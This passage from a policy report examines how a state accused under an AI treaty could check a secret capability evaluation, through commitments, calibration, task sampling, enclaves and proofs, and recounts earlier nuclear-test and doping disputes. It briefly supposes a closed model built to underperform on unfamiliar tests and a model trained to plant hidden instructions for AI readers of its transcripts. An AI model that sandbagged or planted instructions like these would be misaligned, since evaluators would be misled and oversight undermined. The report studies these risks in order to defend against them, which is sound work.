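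The result is better still if the evaluator retires the test as soon as a model passes. Every earlier answer must then have been "over", so only one sequence of answers can come before each submission. Twenty challenges would carry at most a 2% risk of a lucky pass. That limit uses the same correction the evaluator would make for 20 ordinary tests, so the state gains nothing by adapting its model to the answers.

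This is a reason to allow many challenges if the answers are one word long, or very few if they are detailed. If a dispute requires task-level scores, the evaluator should use fresh tasks for the next model. A cyber range calls for the same caution, because if the evaluator reports the step at which each modified model stopped, the state can gradually work out which skills each step requires.

The limit should apply to the whole state. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor controls. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek each had a separate allowance and shared their results, the evaluator would need about three times as many tasks to get the same accuracy.

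### What the host has already seen

Whoever hosts the model receives the test, so some secrecy may be lost before a dispute begins. A typical scaffold resends the whole history on every turn, which gives the host nearly the full transcript. The host would not normally see the grader's rules or hidden test cases, which stay on the evaluator's computers.

CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers. PortBench's tasks therefore passed through the systems that host the American models, but not through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's systems. Whether anyone kept copies depends on the providers' storage rules. If the United States were the accused state, its companies might already know a good deal about the test.

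In *ARC Prize 2025*, ARC-AGI organisers Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call one set of 120 puzzles "semi-private" because they have sent it to commercial services. They keep another 120 fully private. CAISI took its ARC-AGI-2 questions for DeepSeek from the semi-private set, so calling them uncontaminated seems too confident.

K3 is a more awkward case because the British and American agencies tested it before Moonshot released the weights, so they presumably used a copy that someone else hosted. That may be why they ran only some of their cyber tests. If Moonshot or another Chinese company hosted the copy, that company could already have the transcript of K3's successful run.

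AITE reverses the arrangement by having developers submit their models to NIST. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both the models and the test data as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material. Testing at NIST keeps the tasks from the developer, but a Chinese company with a closed model would have to hand that model to the US government.

An evaluator should therefore record who hosted each run and how long the host could keep the data. If the accused state's own company hosted K3's successful run, the evaluator has little reason to withhold that transcript from the state but still has good reason not to publish it.

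## Ways to check a verdict without seeing the tests

An evaluator that keeps its tests secret can still give the accused state evidence about them. The methods range in difficulty from publishing a string of characters or doing a few reruns to using special chips or mathematically proving every calculation the model made.

### Committing to the plan

To make a commitment, the evaluator writes down the tasks, scaffold, budget, stopping rule and threshold score before the first attempt. It runs each file through a public formula that produces a short string, then publishes the strings with a date. If anyone later changes a single character of a file, its string will no longer match. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a commitment must reveal nothing about the file and must not let its owner later pass off a different file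 as the original.

If a hidden file said only "100 million tokens per attempt", China could uncover it by running every plausible budget through the formula until one matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before applying the formula. It should also commit to each task separately, so that it can reveal one without revealing the others.

AISI ran Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones before Moonshot released K3. If AISI had published a commitment to the range then, a judge could confirm that nobody made it easier before K3's attempts. A commitment to the test plan would also address the suspicion that the agencies chose the number of attempts after seeing the results.

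An evaluator could cheat by committing to several plans and opening whichever one suits the results. A treaty could prevent this with a public register that accepts one plan per verdict and counts an unopened plan against the evaluator. It is harder to stop an evaluator from running the test privately, then committing to settings it knows will produce a high score. A closed model's developer would see those trial runs in its usage records, but anyone can run an open-weight model unobserved.

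Honest evaluators sometimes have to change a plan, for example after a crash. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plan in advance, then document and explain each departure from it. They point to medicine and psychology, where registering plans tends to reduce false positives.

If a person or another model scores the answers, the evaluator can also commit to the scores before the grader learns whose answers they were. A pilot study in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI graders changed some of their scores once the grading was no longer blind. Blind grading would matter less for The Last Ones, which counts milestones mechanically.

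None of this shows that the plan was fair. A prompt that names the server to attack still gives the model a hint, even if the evaluator sealed the prompt a month in advance.

### Calibrating on public tests

To calibrate, both sides run the same model with the same scaffold, settings and budget on tasks that everyone can read, then compare results task by task. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. If the results agree, the accused state can no longer blame a badly configured model. If they differ, the two sides can look for the cause without exposing any secret tasks.

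CAISI did a one-sided version of this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. This was a useful check on how CAISI served the model, but it would not catch a faulty scaffold, because a model normally answers such questions without tools. It would also miss small faults, because at V4 Pro's score of 90%, two correctly configured runs could differ by up to about 6 points by chance.

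CAISI acknowledges a larger discrepancy on software tasks, where its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes the gap to likely differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. The evaluators could confirm this in a joint run by changing one of these at a time until the gap closed.

ExploitBench is the obvious calibration test for K3. China could run the public weights with the agencies' settings and compare the result with the agencies' score of 32%. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt in its own capture-the-flag tests, and at that rate 285 similar tasks would cost each side about $2,850. Agreement would show that the agencies ran the model properly, but it would not rule out a hint in The Last Ones.

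An evaluator could cheat by using a clean scaffold for calibration and a tuned one for the secret test. The judge can catch this by checking that both runs match the same scaffold commitment. A state with a closed model could supply a version that performs normally on familiar public tasks and badly on everything else. K3's weights are public, so the evaluator can rule this out by using them for both tests.

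### Sacrificing a random sample of tasks

Someone has to read secret tasks to find faults in them. The evaluator first commits to every task. The two sides then draw a random sample, and the evaluator reveals those tasks along with their prompts, graders and transcripts. The accused state can look for hints, broken graders and tasks unrelated to the threshold.

Suppose 20 of 200 tasks are faulty and the evaluator reveals 20 at random. The chance that every revealed task is sound is C(180, 20) ÷ C(200, 20), or about 11%, so the sample includes at least one faulty task about 89% of the time. If fewer tasks are faulty, a sample of the same size is more likely to miss them all.

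| Tasks revealed out of 200 | 5 faulty | 10 faulty | 20 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 41% | 66% |
| 20 | 41% | 66% | 89% |
| 40 | 68% | 90% | 99% |

A state that disputes a high score should sample only the tasks its model solved. Suppose CTF-Archive were secret and 13 of GLM-5.2's 112 successes on it were false, just enough that correcting them would bring the score below a 35% threshold. Randomly drawing 20 of the 112 successes would expose at least one false success 93% of the time, compared with 62% for drawing 20 of all 285 tasks.

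Finding one fault in the 20 revealed tasks would justify a larger sample, but it would not overturn the verdict. If all 20 are sound, as many as 26 of the 200 tasks could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level.

A reader who samples the tasks must also be able to recognise a fault. OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, so a random sample of 20 would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one flawed task. Those tasks were public all along, and developers still reported scores on them.

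Neither side should control how the sample is chosen. Each can commit to a secret number, and the sum of the two can then determine the sample. The side that reveals its number second might refuse if it dislikes the sum, so the rules should treat a refusal as conceding the point.

The main drawback is the work of replacing the revealed tasks. If a specialist needs a week to write and check each one, replacing 20 tasks takes 20 weeks of work. The evaluator must also run its reference models on the replacements before it can compare scores. If it never replaces the revealed tasks, five challenges will use up half of the 200 tasks, and the error margin on later scores will be about 41% wider.

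*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam whose organisers release all the tasks afterwards. This gives outsiders far more to check, but the organisers must write a new exam each time. The released tasks can still be used for public calibration.

Sampling works poorly for a cyber range, which is effectively one long task. If the 32-step range The Last Ones had a hint at one step, revealing three steps at random would expose the hint only about 9% of the time and would give away part of the route. For sampling to work, the evaluator would need to build several ranges and reveal one.

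### Testing on equivalent fresh tasks

The evaluator can keep the original tasks secret and run the model on new ones. If the original score came from leaked answers or from a scaffold tuned to particular tasks, the model should do worse on the new tasks.

Luck and colleagues show how much results can change on fresh tasks. They attacked auditing schemes in which a model's owner uses cryptography to prove that the model passes a test. An owner who knew the test data in advance could build a model that scored over 99% on the audit but below 30% on fresh samples from the same source. Simple statistical tests did not detect the manipulation. Of the nine published schemes the researchers examined, six were at least partly vulnerable.

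Their remedy is to have the owner commit to the model before the auditor reveals or draws the test data, so that the data is independent of the model. This order protects against owners who want high scores, as in their attacks, and also against an accused state that wants low ones.

The evaluator also has to show that the second set is as hard as the first. It could pair tasks of similar difficulty and toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes into a sealed reserve. It could then run several other models on both sets and express any remaining difference in difficulty on CAISI's item response scale. If the second set were 73 points harder on that scale, a model that solved 50% of the first set would solve only about 40% of the second at the same ability.

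The two sides should agree in advance how large a difference they will accept. The evaluator can't just report that it found no significant difference, because a small test could miss a large difference. With 100 unpaired tasks in each set, chance alone could separate two scores near 50% by up to 14 points.

Tasks that are equally hard for one model may not be equally hard for another. K3 seems relatively better at attacking networks than browsers, so a second set with more browser tasks would underestimate K3 even if American models scored the same on both sets. The reference models should therefore include some with strengths similar to K3's.

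A fresh version of The Last Ones could keep the techniques and the number of steps but change the layout, names and passwords. If GLM-5.2 and the leading US models got about as far on the new range as on the original, K3's results on it would be a fair check of the verdict. An evaluator could save money by changing only the names and passwords. That would catch a memorised solution, but a model that had learned where to look could still find a password left in an obvious backup folder.

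An evaluator could write three reserves and use the one on which the model does best, so it should commit to a single reserve in advance. Even then, the same people probably wrote both the first set and the reserve, with the same blind spots. If the first set was too easy to represent a real network, the reserve probably is too.

### Redacting or summarising transcripts

Some disputes are about a single run, such as the one in which K3 finished the range. The evaluator could redact the run's transcript by replacing each secret with its own label throughout. A reader could then see, for example, that the model found "password A" on "machine 4" and used it on "machine 7".

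| Question about the run | What a redacted transcript shows |
|---|---|
| Did the model use a password before finding it? | A clear answer, if the labels are consistent |
| Did a person send messages during the run? | A clear answer, if the record gives the source of every message |
| How many tokens did the success take? | A clear answer |
| Did the model read a page about the test? | An answer only if the page's address or topic remains |
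| Did the prompt contain a hint? | An answer only if the redaction left the hint readable |
| Was the weakness realistic? | Usually too little to judge |

A redacted transcript can still reveal the test. In the library example, the transcript would show the model searching one database, opening a second source and then changing its answer. A developer could guess from this that some records were outside the main database.

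The two sides could reveal less by agreeing on a list of yes-or-no questions, which neutral experts would answer after reading the full transcript. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides, which they call an "evaluations bot", could one day do this work, handling the sensitive data and reporting only a conclusion. In 2024 they estimated that such a system was one to four years away, and they warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

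An AI reader would also be exposed to text written by the accused state's model. Moonshot could train a model to hide instructions in its transcripts, such as telling any AI reader to report a hint that never existed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for grant proposals that may contain hidden instructions. The system records digital fingerprints of the original and cleaned documents, along with a report of suspicious content. An evaluator could keep the same records for a redacted transcript. A judge with access to the original could then confirm that the evaluator had removed machine names, and not a sentence that helped the model.

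The evaluator could also forge the transcript before committing to it. If the model is open-weight, a neutral laboratory can test for this by feeding the recorded text into the model and checking whether the model would plausibly have written what came next. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an existing tool, TOPLOC, that checks such a record approximately by comparing features of the model's internal calculations. This would not detect forged replies from the simulated network.

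### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave lets an auditor and a developer keep their secrets from each other while the test runs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) introduces a protocol for using one when the two don't trust each other.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data. Under a treaty, a neutral body could take the regulator's role.
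2. If the model is too large, the developer can compress it inside an enclave, which signs a record linking the compressed version to the original.
3. The test enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of what software is running.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
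5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in an isolated compartment and outputs a single overall result.
6. The enclave signs a record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, code and data, and publishes it in a public log.
7. When someone later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave can prove that it is the model that took the test.

This would answer an accused state's objection that the evaluator tested the wrong model or changed the score afterwards. It would also let a state submit a closed model without handing over its weights.

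The prototype was small and slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on three question-and-answer style benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Schnabl and colleagues state that this cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual AI chip, but that figure seems to understate the overhead. Their price table gives $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's price to the GPU's.

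The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, so a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones would take about 21 months. Compression also seems to have lowered the model's score. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, although the two set-ups also allowed different amounts of text.

Newer GPUs with built-in enclaves have removed most of this overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on an eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed a 229-billion-parameter model by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, although a badly configured system slowed by 30 to 40%. With a 3% slowdown, an attempt that costs $85 without protection would cost less than $88. Both researchers work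 at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures. However, a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also reports low overheads, under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one.

K3 would still be difficult to test this way. Its weights need about 2.8 terabytes of memory at 8 bits each, while the eight GPUs together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory. K3 would therefore need at least two such machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between machines. The simulated network would also need protection, because if its 20 or so hosts ran on ordinary computers, whoever operated them could read every command and reconstruct the range.

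### Why enclaves may fail between states

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the enclaves were secure. Scher and Thiergart have doubts about existing AI chips because Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and because the chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have already broken into other makers' enclaves by manipulating memory and by sending malicious signals from the host computer.

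An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the chip maker whose key signs it. The prototype relied on Amazon, and Asad and Grunseid's system relied on Intel and Nvidia. All three are American, so if the United States brought a case against China, China would have to trust companies under US jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" for this kind of verification. They consider it an open problem to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

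Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers. If an American chip and a Chinese chip gave the same result, each side could trust the one it preferred. But the secrets would be inside both chips, and breaking either one would expose them, so a state that wanted to steal the test would only have to break its own chip.

Physical protection could make attestation more secure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work that ties an attestation to a particular registered machine in a secured data centre. If both sides guarded that data centre, an attacker would have to get past the guards as well as the chip's defences. Baker and colleagues recommend building small clusters that rival states can secure together, but list this as future work.

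In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the operator runs the model on ordinary chips and commits to its intermediate calculations. The checker later picks blocks of the calculation at random, and a small enclave repeats them. If the operator had tampered with 1% of the blocks, checking 100 would catch it about 63% of the time, and checking 300 about 95%. This makes large models easier to check because the enclave doesn't have to run the whole model, but it still assumes that the enclave is secure.

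Bicakci says attestation from a secure enclave shows that the correct model and scoring rules processed an unaltered input, not that the evaluation was fair. Attestation doesn't establish whether the test makes sense, and it doesn't stop an evaluator from running 40 enclaves and publishing only the ten results it prefers. Bicakci's system gives an appeal body a signed, timestamped record of each evaluation, but a treaty would also need a register that records every attempt before it begins.

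### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For an AI test, the statement would be that a particular committed model produced a particular output. The developer of a closed model could use such a proof to show an evaluator that it had not substituted a weaker model. In K3's case, the agencies have the weights, so they could produce the proof and China could check it. This would answer many of the same objections as an enclave without relying on a chip maker's honesty.

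Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference were prohibitively slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues cite proof times of up to 15 minutes for a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

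By November that judgement was out of date for short answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times that of ordinary use.

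Solberg's own system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. At that price, proving a test with 200 short questions would cost about $13. Each proof reveals a little about the model's calculations, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could expose a closed model's weights. K3's weights are already public, but an evaluator would also need to hide its prompts.

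A network attack is much harder to prove than a short answer, mainly because it involves more text. FlashProve handles windows of 1,024 tokens and Sable up to 16,384, but the scaffold in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment let the text grow to 130,000 tokens before summarising it. Sable takes 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and about half of that work grows with the square of the length. Extrapolating roughly, one full 130,000-token window would take about four hours. A single attempt could fill many such windows, and K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as Sable's model, though it may not use all of them for each token.

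Both systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model. Ordinary inference rounds numbers in ways that vary with the hardware, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. With FlashProve, the most likely token differs from the original's 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. In a long attack, one different command could change the route. The agencies therefore could not use either system to prove that K3's completed run was genuine. They would have to repeat the test with the whole-number version, and China could object that this version was not K3.

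FlashProve also does not check the random sampling a model uses to generate text, though Sable does. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to cover sampling and ordinary serving while hiding the weights and prompts. But the complete proof reported there is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

A dishonest evaluator would find it easier to cheat in a part of the test the proof doesn't cover than to forge the proof. The proof covers what the model wrote, but not whether the scaffold ran the model's commands or whether anyone tampered with the simulated network's replies. Software bugs are another risk. Computers have checked the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry it out.

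### Following the procedure and choosing a sound one

The most expensive methods prove only that the evaluator followed its stated procedure. Calibration, revealed tasks and fresh tasks are better for finding out whether the procedure was good.

| Method | Evidence that the evaluator followed the procedure | Evidence that the procedure was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Nobody changed the plan after the commitment | None |
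| Calibration | The stated set-up gives the reported scores on public tasks | The set-up runs the model properly |
| Revealed tasks | The revealed tasks match the committed ones | The sample has no visible faults |
| Fresh tasks | Little | The result does not depend on the original tasks |
| Redacted transcript | One run followed the rules, if the redactor is honest | Little, unless a fault survives redaction |
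| Secure enclave | The stated model and test produced the result, if the hardware is secure | None |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated model wrote the output | None |

Enclaves, proofs and commitments would probably not have exposed the misconfiguration in AISI's Zero Energy range. An enclave would have signed all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes, along with a fingerprint of the faulty range. A proof would have confirmed that the model wrote every command, and a commitment would have shown that nobody had altered the faulty configuration. A second range, built and configured separately, would have had a better chance of exposing the fault.

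The right combination of checks depends on who has the weights. China can already run K3 itself, so it would gain most from a calibration run on ExploitBench and a rebuilt version of The Last Ones, with commitments that prevent the evaluator from choosing among results. Enclaves and proofs would add more in a case against Mythos Preview, because outsiders can't otherwise confirm which model Anthropic served.

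## How three earlier measurement disputes were settled

Governments, athletes and trade unions have contested findings by disputing the measurements behind them. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed size, and critics replied that the American method overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. In 2011 the Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu appealed against a doping ban. In the 1970s an American union challenged the results of a secret aptitude test. The three challengers saw different amounts of the evidence.

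| Dispute | What the challenger saw | What stayed secret | What decided the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | Its own records of each explosion | The constants in the US formula, and weapon designs | Measurements at the Soviet test site and a better correction for geology |
| Veerpalu's doping ban | Results for both samples, and late or incomplete data on the limit | Some of the data behind the limit | The ski federation could not prove that the limit was sound |
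| Detroit Edison's aptitude test | Some information about the testing programme | Questions, answer sheets, and scores of employees who had not consented | The court's concern that disclosure would spoil the test |

### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it. American analysts could not visit Soviet tests. They measured the seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union, then converted the size of the waves into a yield with this formula:

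magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The analysts had worked out A and B from American and French explosions, mainly in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why these values didn't suit the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The rock under the Soviet site is cold and solid, so the same explosion sends out stronger waves there. The bias correction is meant to remove this difference.

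The United States had seen the problem on its own territory. When it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993) in *The Politics of Verification*.

Comparisons of different kinds of seismic wave put the gap between Nevada and Kazakhstan at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Because the scale is logarithmic, a gap in magnitude multiplies the apparent yield. The US values of A and B are secret, but if B is about 0.8, which is plausible, a bias of 0.35 multiplies the yield by 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.8), or about 2.7. The table shows what would happen to a Soviet test exactly at the limit.

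| Correction applied | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 411 kilotons |
| Half (0.175) | 248 kilotons |
| Full (0.35) | 150 kilotons |

The middle row is close to what the United States did. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. This made the United States less likely to miss a breach but more likely to allege one that never happened.

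The Alaskan explosion had shown the need for a correction under an earlier president, more than ten years before the Carter administration adopted it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* instead claims that the administration adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons suddenly became legal. The change did suit Carter, who wanted a complete ban on testing.

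The accusers also argued from the size of the largest explosions in Kazakhstan, which grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit before then, the later tests must have exceeded it. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the same pattern had appeared in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. Nobody can tell from relative sizes where the limit falls, either, without knowing the true yield of at least one explosion.

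### A charge that depended on one number

In December 1985 the Reagan administration found that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that the administration maintained this finding in early 1987 while still reviewing its own methods for estimating yields.

Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that six government agencies split evenly over whether a violation was probable. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think it was, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. They disagreed about how large the bias correction should be, and Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge.

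The Office of Technology Assessment tested the charge by looking at the whole record. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out over the limit. Random error should produce this result when both countries test close to the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will have estimates above it.

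The office also published calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the average yield was about 150 kilotons. For one 1981 test, the researchers calculated 176 kilotons from the usual body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, but 161 when they included waves that travel along the surface. Sykes (1987) argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields.

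The treaty's negotiators had expected some of this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. The Office of Technology Assessment thought an estimate would have to reach 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation had probably occurred. This margin works like the guard band discussed earlier for AI scores, and it likewise doesn't protect against a wrong correction.

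The debate in Congress overlooked that distinction. Officials described the method as accurate to a "factor of two", and a Defense Department witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or below. The chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000, so a country could not rely on measurement error to hide its cheating.

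The reply is right about random errors, but a wrong bias correction shifts every reading from the site in the same direction, so a hundred tests reveal no more about the error than one. AISI's Zero Energy range had the same weakness, since all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes began with the same unintended access.

Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining methods. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to a factor of K, their combination is accurate to a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods each accurate to a factor of 2 are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. In Nevada, combining three kinds of measurement with factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 gave a factor of 1.33. To remove the shared error, the United States needed an explosion of known size at the Soviet site.

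### What the joint experiment settled

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Reagan administration said this was accurate to a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons.

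CORRTEX has its own sources of error. Van der Vink and Paine note that, for a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. According to press reports they cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion in the Nevada half of the experiment at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists got 140 using the method that Washington had called inadequate. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and it may well have, because 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. The same margin of error would also have excused many of the disputed Soviet tests.

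The Kazakh half mattered more for the accusation because it gave the Americans an independent yield for a Soviet explosion, which they could compare with their seismic estimate of the same explosion. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that on-site calibration, better knowledge of the geology and new analytical methods had lowered the estimates for past and current Soviet tests. The government dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister writes that the higher bias correction, which Sykes and the geophysicist Jack Evernden had defended, was right.

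The committee ruled out any major violation but said the record was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, for which it saw no clear military reason. It also thought the government's inability to settle the question had been reason enough to negotiate stricter verification. If a result under an AI treaty is too uncertain to support either side, the parties could likewise improve the measurement before anyone imposes a penalty.

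The new rules, signed in June 1990, let each side take on-site measurements of tests above 50 kilotons and inspect those above 35. They also required the use of devices that limited intrusion, and allowed the host to escort visitors and examine their equipment. Inspectors could therefore learn the size of an explosion with less risk of exposing the weapon's secrets.

Outsiders saw much less of the data than the two governments did. The Soviet Union gave the US government the yields of its joint test and five earlier ones. Van der Vink and Paine say the US government refused to publish them even though the Soviet Union had agreed to it. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many other explosions, and a station in Norway had usable recordings of four of them. The yields estimated from those recordings were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones, which is about as accurate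 as CORRTEX was claimed to be. Four explosions are a small sample, but neither government had arranged the data for this purpose.

Van der Vink and Paine believe that American officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so he was hardly neutral. Hafemeister, who had worked inside the government, also thought the 1987 process was politicised. Some of the agencies judging Soviet compliance wanted to keep testing. Whoever judged a case against K3 would likewise have to consider what the accuser stood to gain.

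### Veerpalu and the decision limit

An athlete accused of doping starts with better access to the evidence than the Soviet Union had. The collector divides each sample into an A and a B portion. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can have the B sample analysed and ask for the laboratory's documentation. A clean B sample would expose a mix-up or a mistake in the first analysis.

Veerpalu, a double Olympic champion, gave a sample in January 2011, and both portions tested positive for injected growth hormone. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years, and he took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Postimees' *CAS declares the testing method for the detection of human growth hormone* lists his four grounds: that the test was scientifically invalid, particularly because of its decision limits; that the laboratory lacked accreditation for it; that the staff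 had carried it out improperly; and that his personal circumstances made any positive result meaningless.

The case came to center on the decision limit. Everyone's body makes growth hormone, so finding it in the blood doesn't show that someone injected it. The laboratory instead measures the ratio between different forms of the hormone, which an injection changes, and reports a positive result if the ratio is above the decision limit. Testing a second sample can't reveal a badly chosen limit, because the laboratory applies the same limit to both.

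The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) had set the limits. FasterSkier reports that WADA was supposed to be 99.99% certain that a positive result was not false. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 samples from clean athletes without a single ratio over the limit. With fewer samples, statisticians have to fit a curve to the ratios they have and extend it to extreme values.

A 99.99% limit estimated from a sample of athletes can be fragile. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the typical ratio in clean athletes is 0.7 and the logarithms of their ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The limit is then 0.7 × e^(3.72 × 0.25), or about 1.8. If that standard deviation was estimated from 150 athletes, the true value could easily be 11% higher or lower, so the correct limit could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.0. Leaving out a few unusual athletes or choosing a different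 curve could move the limit further.

In March 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted the test for human growth hormone but rejected Veerpalu's ban. The court's *The Testing Method for the Detection of Human Growth Hormone Reliable* reports that the judges found procedural flaws in the statistical part of the studies behind the test's limits. They also said that many factors suggested Veerpalu had taken the hormone. But the federation had to prove its case, and it had not shown that the risk of a false positive was low enough.

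Disclosure seems to have mattered as much as statistics. A later panel of the same court, quoted in *Cycling doping hGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, said that the Veerpalu decision rested essentially on technical issues such as the federation's "late or incomplete provision of information and data". On that reading, a federation that used the same limits but provided complete data on time might have won.

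A later panel suspended Sinkewitz, a German cyclist, for eight years. It said that the Veerpalu ruling did not undermine the limits as such, and that the panel could treat the measured ratios as evidence and weigh the experts' views on them. FasterSkier had therefore gone too far in thinking that the ruling made it effectively impossible to prosecute anyone else with the same limits. WADA also recalculated the limits. In 2014 the Court of Arbitration for Sport suspended the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka for two years, reversing a decision that it described as "broadly based" on Veerpalu's victory.

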